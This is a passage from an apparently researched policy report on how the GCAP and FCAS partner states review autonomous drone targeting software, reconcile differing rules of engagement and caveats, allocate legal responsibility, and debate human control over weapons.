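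In Britain, serving lawyers from the army, navy and air force carry out the reviews at the Development, Concepts and Doctrine Centre, a defence ministry think tank. They consult engineers, doctors, the manufacturer and the officials buying the weapon, and those experts must confirm the facts before the lawyers sign. Another lawyer at the centre then checks the advice. A review can last as long as the weapon's development, and the ministry can run its own tests if it does not want to rely on the manufacturer's. The review produces formal written advice, which may include limits on how the forces use the weapon. The compendium mentions no power for the lawyers to stop a project themselves.

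Germany's defence ministry has had a permanent steering group since 2015. The ministry's international law branch runs it, with representatives from the equipment, planning, policy and operations departments. The group can follow a project in phases and intervene while the ministry is buying the weapon. Its legal assessment is binding unless someone overrules it, but the decision to introduce the weapon also depends on politics, military need and money.

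The German group looks for more than one lawful use: German forces must be able to use the weapon legally in a sufficiently broad range of meaningful military situations. A drone that is lawful only over unpopulated areas might therefore be judged unfavourably in Germany, whose forces train to defend densely populated land.

Japan's 2025 guideline requires a risk classification and a legal check, which are followed by a technical review, according to a summary by the Ministry of Defense (2025). The guideline does not itself cover a weapon's later purchase or entry into service. Ministry officials do the screening, and The Japan Times questions how objective they can be about their own ministry's projects.

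That doubt applies in Britain and Germany too, where the reviewers belong to the ministry that wants the aircraft. Sweden, which might join Germany and Spain in an alternative to GCAP, has more independent reviewers. Its government appoints a delegation of lawyers, doctors, and military and technical experts that is not part of the government. But the delegation can only advise, not stop a project, and the authority that asked for the review can appeal to the government.

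France, Italy, Spain and Japan have no entries in the compendium. Boulanin and colleagues found in 2020 that eleven of the 27 EU members appeared to have a formal review process and that five had published detailed information about it. France has said since 2020 that it wants states to exchange information on their procedures and define best practice together. Unpublished procedures are a practical problem for partners in a joint programme because British engineers, for example, cannot plan to have test results ready if they do not know what an Italian reviewer will ask for.

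### What autonomy adds

A reviewer assessing a conventional bomb can ask how far the fragments fly and how often the fuse fails, and the answers change little from place to place. A drone that identifies targets may behave quite differently over a desert than over a suburb, so the reviewer has to judge its software in the places where the air force expects to use it.

The reviewer must first decide which software to examine. *Legal Reviews of Military AI Essential but Insufficient* (2026), a commentary on the international law blog Opinio Juris, notes that AI is a set of techniques with many military uses, not a type of weapon. Buchan would exclude a program that only navigates but include one that helps people choose targets, even if a person makes the final decision. The British ministry lists data links and software for processing target data among the items that need review, which would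 include parts of the combat cloud. American practice is narrower because the US Navy and Air Force do not count the aircraft that carries a weapon as a weapon.

Next, the reviewer has to predict the weapon's effects in its expected use. The opacity of machine learning makes those predictions harder to test, according to the Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Military Artificial Intelligence Capabilities*. Suppose software correctly tells launchers from lorries in ten thousand test images, but nobody can explain how. It may be relying on something irrelevant, such as sand that surrounded every launcher in the pictures. An enemy can also exploit such weaknesses. Buchan gives the example of altering a school bus so that a system mistakes it for a military transport vehicle.

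Testing can uncover some of these faults, but the reviewer needs the results, and in a joint programme another country's company may hold them. Germany's steering group expects a complete technical description that covers the weapon's reliability and remaining risks. An Italian company may be reluctant to give such a description to a German ministry that also buys from its competitors. The Japan Times reports that even within Japan, the new guideline's effect depends on how much AI data companies disclose. Access to the source code is a separate issue, since a reviewer can learn a good deal from test results without it.

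Software also changes after the review. Everyone agrees that a state must review a new weapon, but Article 36 does not define "new", and a jointly operated drone may receive several updates a year. Buchan argues that only a material change calls for another review. Turning a defensive computer program into one that attacks enemy networks would require one, but making an airframe lighter to save fuel would not. Australia and some scholars favour reviewing autonomous weapons throughout their service. Boulanin and colleagues warn that easily modified software might lead to constant reassessment, and they do not settle which changes should trigger a new review.

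Buchan's test is more workable, but it is hard to apply to a trained recogniser. Engineers can retrain one without changing the surrounding program or adding a function. The drone still finds launchers, but it may make different mistakes in different places. Whether the retraining is material depends on how much the mistakes have changed, and someone has to run tests to find out.

Britain and Germany also publish different thresholds for reviewing a weapon after it changes. Britain says it will review a system again after any change in its use or capability, while Germany refers to weapons that have been "significantly modified". The same update could therefore require a review in Britain but not in Germany, even if both governments applied their own rules correctly.

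A recogniser that kept learning during operations would be even harder to review, because its software could change after its first flight. The partners can avoid this by keeping the trained model unchanged between releases. Each country's lawyers would then at least review the same version, and its pilots would fly that version.

### A recogniser that one country rejects near towns

Suppose Britain, Italy and Japan all fly the same escort drone in 2038. An enemy has begun to disguise missile launchers as civilian lorries, and the drone's recognition software misses them. The manufacturer retrains the software on new pictures and sends the update to all three air forces.

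In tests, the new version finds 95 per cent of the launchers and mistakes one civilian lorry in 200 for a launcher. On a plateau with two launchers and twenty civilian lorries, the drone will usually find both launchers, and about one time in ten it will also flag a lorry. In a town with two launchers and 2,000 civilian lorries, it will flag about ten lorries along with the launchers. Roughly five out of every six vehicles it marks for attack there will be civilian, even though the software is as accurate as on the plateau.

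The Italian reviewer approves the update for open country and rejects it for use within five kilometres of a town. The British reviewer approves it everywhere because British pilots must examine a live picture of each vehicle before an attack. The Japanese reviewer approves it because Japan intends to use the drone over the sea and on thinly populated islands. All three have seen the same results and may read the law in the same way. Their decisions differ because reviewers assess a weapon for its expected use, which is different for each air force.

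A restriction like Italy's would not be unusual. The Netherlands told Boulanin and Verbruggen that it had approved very few weapons or types of ammunition without conditions. Buchan describes a similar case, an armed vehicle that distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on firm ground and in good weather, but much less well in rough conditions. The reviewer could give commanders a checklist of the conditions in which they may use it.

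Italy's decision binds only Italy, so it does not block the release. If the Italian air force keeps the old version, the manufacturer must maintain two versions, and every later security fix has to work with both. Italian drones would also keep missing the disguised launchers, including those in open country, where the new version is acceptable. If the air force installs the update with a restriction, it has to enforce the restriction through pilots' orders or the drone's settings, and a new setting needs separate testing.

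Italy could also ask for a better recogniser, which would help everyone if retraining on street scenes reduced the errors. But someone would have to pay for the work, and if all three countries waited, British and Japanese crews would face launchers that their drones could not detect. It seems more sensible to release the update to the countries that have approved it and improve it afterwards, provided the contract allows partners to run different versions for a while.

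The British and Japanese approvals remain valid, but the Italian finding is evidence about software both countries use, and a careful reviewer would want to see it. Belgium's rules provide for re-examining any weapon when relevant new information appears after the legal advice. The British approval depends on pilots catching the software's errors. If an exercise showed that pilots approved most false labels after accepting several correct ones in a row, the British reviewer would have to reconsider. Whatever the reviewer decided, a commander who knew of the problem would also have to take it into account before each attack, because the law requires every feasible precaution to spare civilians.

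Joint missions are more difficult. For example, a British drone over the edge of a town might label a lorry as a launcher, and the label would be sent through the combat cloud to an Italian pilot's display. The pilot's own drones are not allowed to use the new recogniser there, but that software produced the label. If Italy objects because the software is unreliable near towns, the objection applies equally to the label. The pilot can respect that objection only if the display shows which version of the software produced the label and where. If it shows only a red symbol marked "launcher", the recogniser's output would bypass the Italian restriction without anyone having decided to ignore it.

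Planners could send Italian drones to the plateau and British ones to the town. This works until a launcher drives from the plateau into the town and the Italian drone has to break off. It also leaves British crews with most of the attacks in which civilians are at risk. The British government might accept that division of labour for one operation but object to it as a permanent feature of the alliance.

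If Germany had joined and its reviewer had imposed the same limit, the effect could be greater, because the requirement to be five kilometres from the nearest town is hard to meet in central Europe. Under its own criterion, the German steering group might conclude that too few useful situations remained and reject the weapon, even though Italy could accept the restriction.

### Sharing the evidence but not the verdict

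The partners could test the software together and let each country decide for itself whether the weapon is lawful. Article 36 requires each state to make that decision, but it does not require each state to run every test itself. Belgium's review commission is already allowed to use other states' results and can still run its own tests.

A useful common file would contain more than an average error rate. In the example, the Italian reviewer needed to know how many civilian lorries there would be for each launcher, and how the software performed in streets as well as on open ground. The file should also list what nobody has tested, such as snow, smoke or a type of lorry common in only one region, so that each reviewer can spot the gaps that matter for their country's plans.

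Governments have begun to discuss how they review autonomous weapons, but so far in general terms. Experts from eight states met in Sydney in April 2024, according to a summary reprinted in *Weapons* on the blog barnoldlaw (2024). Britain was the only one of the six partners there, although Sweden and the United States also took part. *Progressing the Legal Review of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2025) reports on a further meeting in Geneva in March 2025, where officials voluntarily presented their national practices. Knowing how a partner organises its reviews is helpful, but it does not show what that partner found wrong with a particular drone.

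Secrecy is the main obstacle to going further. Governments usually classify their reviews, which also contain manufacturers' trade secrets. The training pictures may be even more sensitive, because a clear image of an enemy's newest launcher can reveal which satellite or agent obtained it. Instead of exchanging pictures, each partner could run the shared recogniser on its own secret collection and tell the others only the scores, the type of terrain and the kinds of mistake. The others would have to trust that the collection was a fair test, but they could compare the scores with their own. Countries willing to build a fighter together ought to be able to share these results, and if one refuses, the others' reviewers should treat its assurances with more caution.

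Common test standards would make such scores comparable. The European Defence Agency's *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence* (2025), a paper by officials and companies including Airbus, Thales, Indra and MBDA, makes recommendations on test facilities for defence AI and on managing gradual changes to it. Italy's defence ministry and Leonardo contributed, but Britain and Japan are not members of the agency, so GCAP would have to adopt such standards by a separate decision or write its own.

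A common standard can specify how to measure the rate of false alarms, but it is much less likely to settle how many are lawful. The law forbids excessive civilian harm but sets no numerical limit, and one government's lawyers may accept a risk that another's do not. There is some danger that national reviewers would simply approve whatever passed the agreed test, especially in a small ministry with two or three specialists. The partners could reduce that danger by leaving the pass mark out of the standard, so that each reviewer has to set one and give reasons for it.

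Reviews at several stages would reveal disagreements while they are still easy to resolve. Switzerland starts its reviews when officials draft a weapon's specifications and requires confirmation that the weapon is lawful before the final purchase. Germany can match its review to the steps of a weapon's development. GCAP could similarly have the three countries' lawyers comment on the drone's requirements before the current design contract ends, again when the first recogniser is ready for testing, and once more before it enters service.

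The drawback of an early review is that lawyers can assess only a plan. Lawyers who approved the requirements in 2027 may find in 2034 that the finished target recogniser confuses buses with launchers. By then their government will have spent billions and will be reluctant to accept the finding. Early approval should therefore be provisional, and the partners should say so in writing.

The partners need a rule on who is told about software updates. The simplest would be to notify every country's reviewer of every change to the targeting software, with the test results, and let each decide whether the change meets its own threshold for a new review. Most notices would need only a quick look, but a new type of target, new training data or a reduced role for the pilot should always prompt a full examination, even if the manufacturer calls the change minor. An air force may need some updates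 within days, and Britain already allows accelerated reviews for urgent needs. A fast review with a temporary restriction, such as not using the new target recogniser near towns until it has been tested there, would be safer than no review.

None of these measures would remove a genuine disagreement about the law, but the partners could find out about it early. As part of the weapon review, Norway's reviewers check, as far as they can, whether allied forces have different legal obligations or interpret them differently, and assess how any differences would affect joint operations. A GCAP partner that did the same could tell its air force, before the drone entered service, which of its allies' drones could not take over an attack.

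## How do air forces with different rules of engagement fight together?

Allied air forces have fought together for decades under different rules. Their governments agree on limits for the whole coalition, each government then sets stricter limits for its own forces, and planners give each task to a country whose rules permit it. NATO used this method over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Libya. The method depends on people having time to notice a conflict between rules, refuse a task and find someone else to do it. Escort drones that pass tasks to one another in flight would take away most of that time.

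### Common rules, caveats and the red card

At the start of a NATO operation, the member governments approve common rules of engagement and can widen them later. In March 2003, when NATO aircraft were protecting Turkey against a possible Iraqi attack, the alliance's military commander asked for authority to attack any aircraft with recognisably hostile intent. The governments agreed the next day, and the new rules took effect the day after that, according to the German Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 7 May 2008* (2008).

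The common rules are an upper limit, and each government can set stricter limits for its own forces, called national caveats, such as a ban on leaving a region or on offensive operations. Some governments declare their caveats in writing, but others leave them unwritten, so commanders discover them only when a contingent refuses a task. *Comparing Caveats* (Saideman and Auerswald, 2012), a study of the war in Afghanistan, also describes "soft caveats", which units impose on themselves to avoid a political row at home.

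The headquarters applies the rules when it assigns flights in the air tasking order, a document, usually issued daily, that sets out which aircraft each unit must send, when, where and for what purpose. Planners normally start work on it two or three days ahead. Each country has an officer who holds its red card, the power to tell the commander that the country cannot or will not take part in a task. The officer follows instructions from home and may have to telephone the capital if those instructions do not cover the case.

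A red card does not necessarily stop an attack. If an Italian officer objects to a target, the planners can give it to a French aircraft without settling which government has the better rule. This works only if another aircraft can reach the target and the other governments do not object to the target itself.

### Kosovo, 1999

In the Kosovo war, governments often objected to the target itself. NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days from 24 March 1999 to end its forces' violence against Kosovo's Albanians. Thirteen of the nineteen members sent aircraft, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Airpower Made It Work*. The allies began with about fifty approved targets because they expected the Yugoslav president to give in within days.

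During NATO's Kosovo campaign, allied governments and senior commanders reviewed many targets one by one. *Kosovo Air Operations* (2001), a report by the US congressional auditor GAO, found that 495 of the 778 fixed targets approved by the commanding general also needed higher approval, which often took two more weeks. Over 150 were still awaiting approval when the bombing ended. Some approvals were withdrawn so late that aircraft turned back on their way to the target. In one case, planners wanted to shut down an oil refinery but received permission to hit only parts of it, so it was not fully disabled. Later in the campaign, the general gained authority to approve fixed targets himself if an attack was likely to cause fewer than twenty civilian casualties.

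The auditors do not say which allies refused targets. *Allied unity*, an article on a personal website, cites an October 1999 BBC report that NATO's air commander, the American general Michael Short, criticised France for vetoing a number of targets. Short was a party to the dispute, so his remark is better evidence of American frustration than of how often France refused.

The United States planned missions by stealth aircraft and cruise missiles outside the common system, in a separate American tasking order, largely to protect secret information about them. This gave American commanders more freedom but weakened the other allies' control, because their officers could not object to missions they did not know about. It also made coordination harder, because allied crews could meet aircraft that were missing from their own order.

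Several American officers told the auditors that concessions to allies had made the campaign longer, two or three times as long in some estimates. Nobody can test that claim. The auditors suggested that the same concessions may have kept the alliance united, and NATO needed its allies' bases as well as their votes. Many of its aircraft flew from Italy, so a faster plan that Italy could not support might have been impossible to carry out.

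### German Tornados in Afghanistan, 2007

Germany's reconnaissance flights in Afghanistan raised the separate problem of how a country can control what allies do with its information. NATO led the International Security Assistance Force (ISAF) there, which had a United Nations mandate to help the Afghan government keep order. The United States led a separate operation, Enduring Freedom, which hunted terrorists and relied on the right of self-defence.

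On 9 March 2007 the Bundestag agreed to send Tornado reconnaissance jets to ISAF. DW's *Court Allows Afghanistan Mission* (2007) reported that the deployment consisted of six jets and about 200 personnel, and that its mandate barred them from combat. Members of the opposition Left Party took the government to court because they feared the jets would still supply the coordinates for other countries' bombs.

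Germany's most senior officer, General Wolfgang Schneiderhan, explained the safeguards to the judges. Only people working for ISAF could request a flight. The aircraft could not transmit pictures in flight, so staff put them in a database after landing, marked them confidential and protected them with a personal access code. ISAF then decided whether to pass anything to the American-led operation. Its plan allowed this only if ISAF's mission or the safety of its troops required it.

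The Federal Constitutional Court found these precautions sufficient in its *Judgment of the Second Senate of 3 July 2007* (2007), but noted that NATO or its members might share responsibility for an unlawful American-led attack if it were traceable to the Tornado pictures.

The arrangement gave people time to apply the German restriction after the aircraft landed and before the pictures were released. There would be no such pause on a combat cloud, because an escort drone could send a launcher's position to every aircraft in the formation within a second or two. Any limit on how the data could be used would have to be sent with it.

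### Libya, 2011

The air campaign over Libya included countries that bombed, countries that only patrolled and one that withdrew. The United Nations Security Council authorised force to protect civilians on 17 March 2011. A coalition began attacks two days later, and NATO took command of the whole air operation on 31 March. By the end of October, NATO aircraft had flown over 26,500 sorties, including more than 9,700 strike sorties, according to NATO's *Last Air Mission of Unified Protector concluded* (2011).

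Twelve of the 28 members provided aircraft. Britain, France, Canada, Belgium, Denmark and Norway bombed targets on the ground. Italy opened its bases at once but did not bomb until late April. Spain and the Netherlands enforced the no-fly zone without attacking ground targets. The burden was therefore uneven. British aircraft alone flew about 2,100 strike sorties, according to the historian Sebastian Ritchie.

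The headquarters learned to deal with national objections early. *Reflections on Operation Unified Protector* (Phinney, 2014) describes how the head of intelligence brought the senior national representatives into the working group that chose targets. By the time the commander approved a target, they had usually resolved their governments' concerns, and the country assigned to attack it was ready. The headquarters issued 218 tasking orders during the campaign, about one a day, so an objection could normally wait for the next order.

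Strikes on moving targets could not wait that long, so commanders drew a "restricted fire line" on the map. Within the rules of engagement, crews could attack on their own authority on one side of the line but had to ask headquarters first on the other. The line is a useful precedent for escort drones because it settled in advance who could decide, and where. But the crews were still people who knew their own country's rules. Phinney mentions one crew that steered a laser-guided bomb away from its target because a civilian had approached, and another that called off a second attack when Libyan emergency workers arrived.

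Germany's withdrawal from AWACS flights during the 2011 Libya war was a caveat applied to a jointly owned aircraft. NATO's AWACS planes, which carry a large radar and direct other aircraft, fly with mixed crews from many members, and about a third of the crew members were German. In the motion *Stopp der Überwachung des libyschen Luftraums durch AWACS-Luftfahrzeuge*, the opposition politicians Höger, Schäfer and colleagues (2011) complained that the fleet had been watching Libyan airspace around the clock since 7 March with German participation. After Germany decided to stay out of the war, it withdrew 60 to 70 crew members from flights over the Mediterranean and took four ships back under national command (SAnews, *Germany withdraws from NATO operations*, 23 March 2011).

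Westerwelle (2011) defended the decision two days later in *Speech by Foreign Minister Guido Westerwelle to the German Bundestag*. He said that because Germany would not fight in Libya, keeping its crews on the aircraft would be "unconstitutional". The constitution allowed the crews to stay only if parliament approved, and the government could have asked for that approval.

NATO kept the aircraft flying by swapping crews. On 25 March the Bundestag voted 407 to 113 to send up to 300 soldiers for AWACS flights over Afghanistan, which freed other countries' crews for Libya (Stars and Stripes, *Germany to increase role in Afghanistan, stay out of Libya*, 2011). The swap worked because trained crews were available elsewhere and NATO had some days to move them.

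### What causes caveats, and what they cost

Commanders in Afghanistan knew of between fifty and eighty national restrictions, and nobody could count the unwritten ones. Saideman and Auerswald interviewed about 85 officials and officers to find out why some countries imposed so many more than others. The table lists their ratings for the FCAS and GCAP partners alongside what each did over Libya. Japan's forces did not take part in the operations in Afghanistan or Libya.

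| Country | Caveats in Afghanistan, to 2009 | Air campaign over Libya, 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | Loose | Bombed |
| France | Medium, then loose | Bombed |
| Italy | Tight | Bombed from late April |
| Spain | Tight | Patrolled only |
| Germany | Tight | Withdrew its AWACS crews |

Saideman and Auerswald attribute much of the difference to how countries are governed. Parties in a coalition government have to bargain over a deployment, and the reluctant ones demand conditions. Of the eight countries they classed as having coalition governments for at least part of the war, all but Denmark had significant caveats. A president, or a prime minister with a majority, can decide more freely, so their experience matters more. French troops gained freedom when Nicolas Sarkozy succeeded Jacques Chirac. Canadian troops did in 2005, when Rick Hillier, a general who had been frustrated by caveats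 in the field, took charge of the armed forces.

Public opinion only partly explained how tightly countries restricted their troops. On average, only 21 per cent of Poles supported the mission, compared with 38 per cent of Germans, yet Polish troops had loose caveats and German troops had tight ones. Countries that had suffered terrorist attacks did not consistently give their troops more freedom either.

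Libya fits the theory less well. Britain, Denmark and Norway all had coalition governments in 2011, and all three bombed. Spain is an exception in both campaigns, since Saideman and Auerswald class it as having a single-party majority. A country's form of government may therefore be a better guide to how easily it can change its caveats than to how strict they will be. One partner in a joint aircraft programme may be able to change its limits after a telephone call, while another may need a new bargain between parties.

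Comparisons of this kind also have a basic weakness, because scholars have no agreed definition of a caveat and two studies may count different things, as Fermann and Frost-Nielsen point out in *Conceptualizing caveats for political research* (2018). In *Conditional commitments* (2017), Frost-Nielsen treats caveats as a way for states to hold back part of their effort in a coalition. Seen this way, a caveat may be a state's condition for contributing at all. A commander who complains that Spanish jets will not bomb should compare them with having no Spanish jets, as well as with having ones that will.

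The need for national approval still caused delays. In 2004 Canadian officials sometimes took 24 hours or more to answer requests from their commander in Kabul, who had to find other troops while he waited. After a mass prison break in 2008, a French training team and its Afghan battalion arrived about a day late because the team needed permission from Paris, according to Canadian officers. Countries with tight caveats also lost influence. Saideman and Auerswald thought Canada had more say than Germany, although Germany had more troops in Afghanistan, because Canadian troops were willing to go where the fighting was.

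### Allies bound by different law

A government cannot lift a treaty obligation by changing its orders, as it can with a caveat. The Convention on Cluster Munitions, in force since 2010, bans weapons that scatter many small bombs over an area and forbids members to help anyone else do what it prohibits. All six partner governments have joined it, but the United States has not. Without an exception, a British officer who planned refuelling for American bombers might break the treaty if one of them carried cluster bombs.

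Article 21 of the Convention on Cluster Munitions lets members take part in military operations with countries outside the treaty that might use cluster munitions. Members still may not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer these weapons themselves, or expressly request their use when the choice of weapon is exclusively theirs. They must also try to discourage their allies from using them. A British soldier may therefore ask an American aircraft for help against an enemy position and let the crew choose the weapon, but may not ask for a cluster bomb if the choice rests with Britain alone.

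Partners could write a similar clause about autonomy. A country that requires a person to approve each target might agree to fly beside drones that do not need such approval, while promising never to order one to attack without it. But ground crews load cluster bombs before take-off, so everyone can know which aircraft carries them, whereas a drone's degree of autonomy may depend on a setting that changes in flight. A pilot who asks "any available drone" to destroy a radar may not know whether the one that responds will wait for a person's approval. The clause would work only if the pilot's display showed each drone's mode and let the pilot exclude any that would not wait for approval.

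Article 21 also depends on knowing which country used the weapon. This is clear when an American crew drops an American bomb, but much less clear when a drone and the person directing it belong to different countries.

### A German sensor, a British pilot and an Italian drone

Suppose Germany has joined GCAP, and in 2040 a British fighter leads a German and an Italian escort drone in defence of an ally. The German drone finds a mobile air-defence launcher beside a road. The British pilot orders an attack. Only the Italian drone is close enough, so it releases the weapon.

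All three countries' rules apply, along with the common rules of the operation. The British pilot needs authority under British orders. Italy's caveats still apply to the Italian drone, because a foreign pilot cannot permit Italian forces to do something Italy has forbidden. Germany may have limited the use of its data, as it did with the Tornado pictures. The attack can go ahead only if it stays within all these limits.

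A joint attack may still lack a check that each country would have made on its own. Germany may share an uncertain identification because it expects the person ordering the attack to examine the target. The British pilot may see only a symbol marked "launcher" and assume that German staff have confirmed it. Italian officials may have agreed to accept British orders because British pilots normally look at a live picture first. In that case, each country has relied on another's check, and nobody has looked for people beside the launcher. The partners can prevent this only by naming who must make the check and ensuring that person receives the live picture.

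Some partners can also refuse more easily than others. Germany can withhold its data, but it cannot take back a position that other aircraft have already received. The British pilot can decline to attack. Italy has nobody on board the drone that fires. In a crewed Italian jet, the pilot would be a second safeguard after the officer with the red card, like the crew that steered its bomb away from a civilian in Libya. Without a pilot on board, Italy has to link the drone to an officer elsewhere, build its refusal into the software (discussed in a later section), or trust the British pilot to apply Italian limits.

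An officer elsewhere would have very little time to answer. Assume the launcher will be under cover 90 seconds after the German drone detects it. The software takes 10 seconds to identify the launcher, the British pilot takes 20 to decide, the Italian drone needs 25 to reach its release point, and the weapon flies for 15. These steps take 70 seconds in total. If the request reaches the Italian officer only after the British pilot has decided, and the drone waits for a reply before moving, the officer has the remaining 20 seconds to open the picture, understand it and answer, which leaves no time to call Rome.

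The partners could gain time by sending the picture to the Italian officer and the British pilot at the same time. The officer could then study it for 45 seconds without delaying anyone, from the tenth second until the drone reached its release point at the fifty-fifth. Using the 20 spare seconds as well would give the officer 65. That might be enough for a trained officer with clear instructions and one drone to watch, but probably not for an officer watching eight.

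The partners would also have to decide what the drone does if the Italian officer does not respond. If it fires unless Italy objects, jamming the officer's link removes the Italian veto. If it waits for Italy to agree, jamming stops the attack, as with any drone that needs approval over a radio link.

### Who is responsible if the attack is unlawful?

An honest mistake does not always make an attack unlawful. But the attack would be unlawful if the picture clearly showed a family beside the launcher, the expected harm was excessive and the British pilot attacked anyway. The main rules for dividing responsibility between the three countries are the articles on state responsibility, completed in 2001 by the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts. The articles are not a treaty, but courts treat many of them as customary law.

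Britain is responsible for its pilot because the pilot belongs to its armed forces. Italy's position depends on how it contributed the drone. Under Article 6, when one state places an organ, such as a military unit, at another's disposal to exercise the receiving state's governmental authority, the unit's acts count as those of the receiving state. The commission's commentary requires the unit to act under the receiving state's exclusive direction and control. An Italian drone unit that still takes instructions from Rome and can refuse tasks would not meet this test, so its part in the attack would still count as Italy's.

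Keeping more control over its drone therefore helps Italy enforce its own rules, but makes it harder to treat the attack as purely British. If Italy hands the drone over completely, it may shift responsibility for the unit's acts to Britain, but it loses the power to refuse. If it lends the drone without any personnel, Article 6 fits poorly because a drone is equipment, not an organ of the state, and the loan would look more like assistance.

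Under Article 16, a state is responsible for helping another to commit an unlawful act if it knows the circumstances and the act would also be unlawful for the helper. The commentary adds that the helper must intend to facilitate the act, although lawyers dispute how strict that requirement is. Germany would not be responsible under this article if a German unit sent an accurate position and knew nothing of the family. If German staff had seen the family in the picture and kept guiding the weapon, the case against Germany would be much stronger. Germany could also be responsible for its own failure to take precautions, whatever Britain did.

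Article 16 covers only assistance with an unlawful act, which is also why the cluster munitions treaty needs its own ban on assistance. An American cluster bomb attack does not breach a treaty that the United States has not joined. If the attack breaks no other rule, Article 16 does not apply to an ally that assists it. Similarly, breaking Italy's caveat on autonomy may be a serious matter between Italy and Britain, but it would not by itself make an attack unlawful under international law.

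Under Article 47, an injured state can pursue each of the states responsible for the same unlawful act, but it may not recover more in total than it lost. Britain could not avoid a claim by pointing out that the weapon came from an Italian drone. The partners would then have to settle their shares among themselves, which would be hard without a record of what each country's people saw and ordered.

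### When the German parliament has to agree

Germany would have needed parliament's approval long before the launcher appeared. The Federal Constitutional Court ruled in 1994, in a case that included AWACS flights over the Adriatic, that parliament must approve the use of armed forces abroad. In 2003 the government sent German AWACS crews to watch Turkish airspace without asking parliament. It called the flights routine for the alliance and pointed out that the aircraft were unarmed. A parliamentary group sued, and in 2008 the court found that the government had violated parliament's rights.

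The judges reasoned that even unarmed soldiers are involved in an armed operation if they supply information that is important for the use of weapons, carry out reconnaissance that directly guides an attack, or have the authority to order one. They also refused to judge each part of an integrated military system separately. Parliament's approval is necessary when there are concrete reasons to expect involvement in fighting, so it did not matter that nobody had attacked Turkey.

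The timing of that approval is especially relevant to automated systems. The judges said that parliament must decide before the allies begin procedures that are hard to reverse in practice. Once the AWACS crews were ready to direct fighters and the rules allowed an immediate response, only Iraq's behaviour would determine whether Germans took part in combat. A vote after the shooting started would have been too late, except in an emergency.

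The same reasoning would probably apply to the Germans who operated the escort drone or supplied its data to the formation, even though nobody was on board. Parliament would have to approve the deployment before the drone joined a network in which its data could lead to an attack within seconds. It would not have to approve each target. If it had not approved the deployment, the formation would have to fly without the German drone and its data.

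Losing one country's contribution could be serious. General Dora told the court that Germany could not in practice have withdrawn its crews from the 2003 flights without forcing NATO to end the AWACS operation. In 2011, however, the alliance found replacements for German crews within days. The partners should therefore test, in exercises, whether a GCAP formation still works without one country's drones and data.

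### What the partners can settle before take-off

A red card works when there are hours to decide, because the officer can study the target and call home while planners look for another aircraft. In a fast attack, most of that work has to be done before the mission starts. Air forces already do some of it beforehand in crewed operations, where pilots take off knowing what they may attack. Partners now also have to make those limits clear to foreign pilots and to machines.

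The partners could begin by agreeing, for each mission, who may give orders to whose drones. Italy might let any British pilot direct its drones against air-defence launchers in open country, require an Italian officer's approval near towns, and forbid attacks on vehicles carrying people. A map with a boundary like the one used over Libya could show pilots where they need approval. The display should remove the Italian drone from the list of available weapons as soon as a target falls outside Italy's limits, so that the British pilot does not lose time on a request Italy will refuse.

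Unwritten caveats cannot work in such a system. A commander who suspects that an ally will refuse a task can quietly ask someone else, but a drone needs an explicit instruction. Governments may dislike writing one, because it would reveal their limits to allies and, if it leaked, to the enemy. If an enemy learned, for example, that Italian drones would not fire within a certain distance of a school, it would place launchers near schools. The partners could reduce this risk by showing a foreign pilot only whether a drone is available for a particular target, not why.

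Planners should also name a substitute for each task before take-off. If the Italian drone cannot attack, the request might go to a British drone further away, and the pilot should know how much longer that would take. If there is no substitute, the formation may need a different route or a second armed drone. Coalition headquarters have long found substitutes when a partner refuses a task, but here planners would have to find them in advance.

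NATO's plan for autonomous systems sets a goal for allies to be able to deploy them together and "effectively manage different levels of autonomy". It refers to shared principles, such as lawfulness and accountability, but does not specify who must approve an attack or how quickly an ally must be able to refuse one. Japan is not a NATO member, so GCAP would need its own agreement.

A bus may stop beside the launcher after all the approvals are in place. For unforeseen cases like this, the partners could make it easier to stop an attack than to start one. Only the pilots and officers on the agreed list could order the Italian drone to fire, but anyone in the formation who saw the bus could tell it to hold fire. Some attacks would fail because someone was too cautious, and the abort signal would need protection against enemy imitation. For automatic defence against incoming missiles, the partners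 could reasonably make it easier to start firing than to stop.

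## What did FCAS do about human control, and what is GCAP doing?

FCAS had a public discussion about human control years before anyone had designed the aircraft, but nearly all the participants were German and the programme did not have to follow their advice. In GCAP, a treaty body can put binding requirements into the companies' contracts, but the three members do not appear to have published a joint position on human control.

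### The FCAS Forum

Airbus and Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute for communication and information processing, started the FCAS Forum in September 2019, while France and Germany were still studying basic concepts. They wanted engineers to treat ethical and legal rules as design requirements from the beginning, an approach they called "ethics by design". The forum's *Topics & Protocols* (2023) lists attendees including officials from the German defence and foreign ministries, air force officers, the head of the foreign intelligence service, academics, a Catholic bishop and a novelist.

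Airbus's campaign director for FCAS ran the meetings jointly with Wolfgang Koch, FKIE's chief scientist, so the company presumably hoped to win public acceptance as well as advice. But the forum published its minutes, which contain some blunt criticism of Airbus's work.

At the first full working session in October 2020, Thomas Grohs, Airbus's chief architect for FCAS, promised that the operator would keep ultimate control and that software would only provide support, according to the FCAS Forum's *Protocol of the working-group on the responsible use of technologies* (2020). He also acknowledged that no ethical guideline yet covered how far the system might take decisions from the operator. One idea was to build in interruption points designed to make a person question a decision.

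Koch pointed out that people often cannot react manually in time to very fast threats. Designers would therefore have to justify a high degree of automation and decide which tasks a machine could take over, distinguishing between weapons used against machines and weapons used against people. FKIE had already programmed rules of engagement into a small group of reconnaissance and attack drones, and Koch wanted to use that experience in FCAS.

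Sarah Spiekermann, a professor in Vienna, proposed a procedure for turning values into technical requirements. A project team lists the values that matter to everyone the system affects, managers rank them, and engineers derive the requirements from the ranking. In the discussion, participants noted that any culture could follow this procedure but the results would differ. French and German engineers could therefore both apply it correctly and derive different requirements for the same drone.

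At that point they had no official channel for comparing results. According to the minutes, there was no official exchange on ethics with France or Spain from an engineering point of view. Some Airbus employees had started their own Franco-German discussion, but the governments were not involved.

### How German officials saw France

At the same meeting, the German diplomat John Reyels led a session on how to involve the partners. The minutes list three differences between France and Germany. Germans were more critical of technology, as their debate about drones had shown, while President Emmanuel Macron wanted France to be among the world's top five AI nations. The French armed forces enjoyed great prestige and were willing to intervene around the world. And French society had seen nuclear weapons as protection during the Cold War, whereas the nuclear debate of the 1980s had deeply affected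 Germany.

The minutes also list what the two countries had in common. Both had long practice in compromise and legal systems based on written codes. French policy was based on values too, and human control was a basic principle of the French armed forces.

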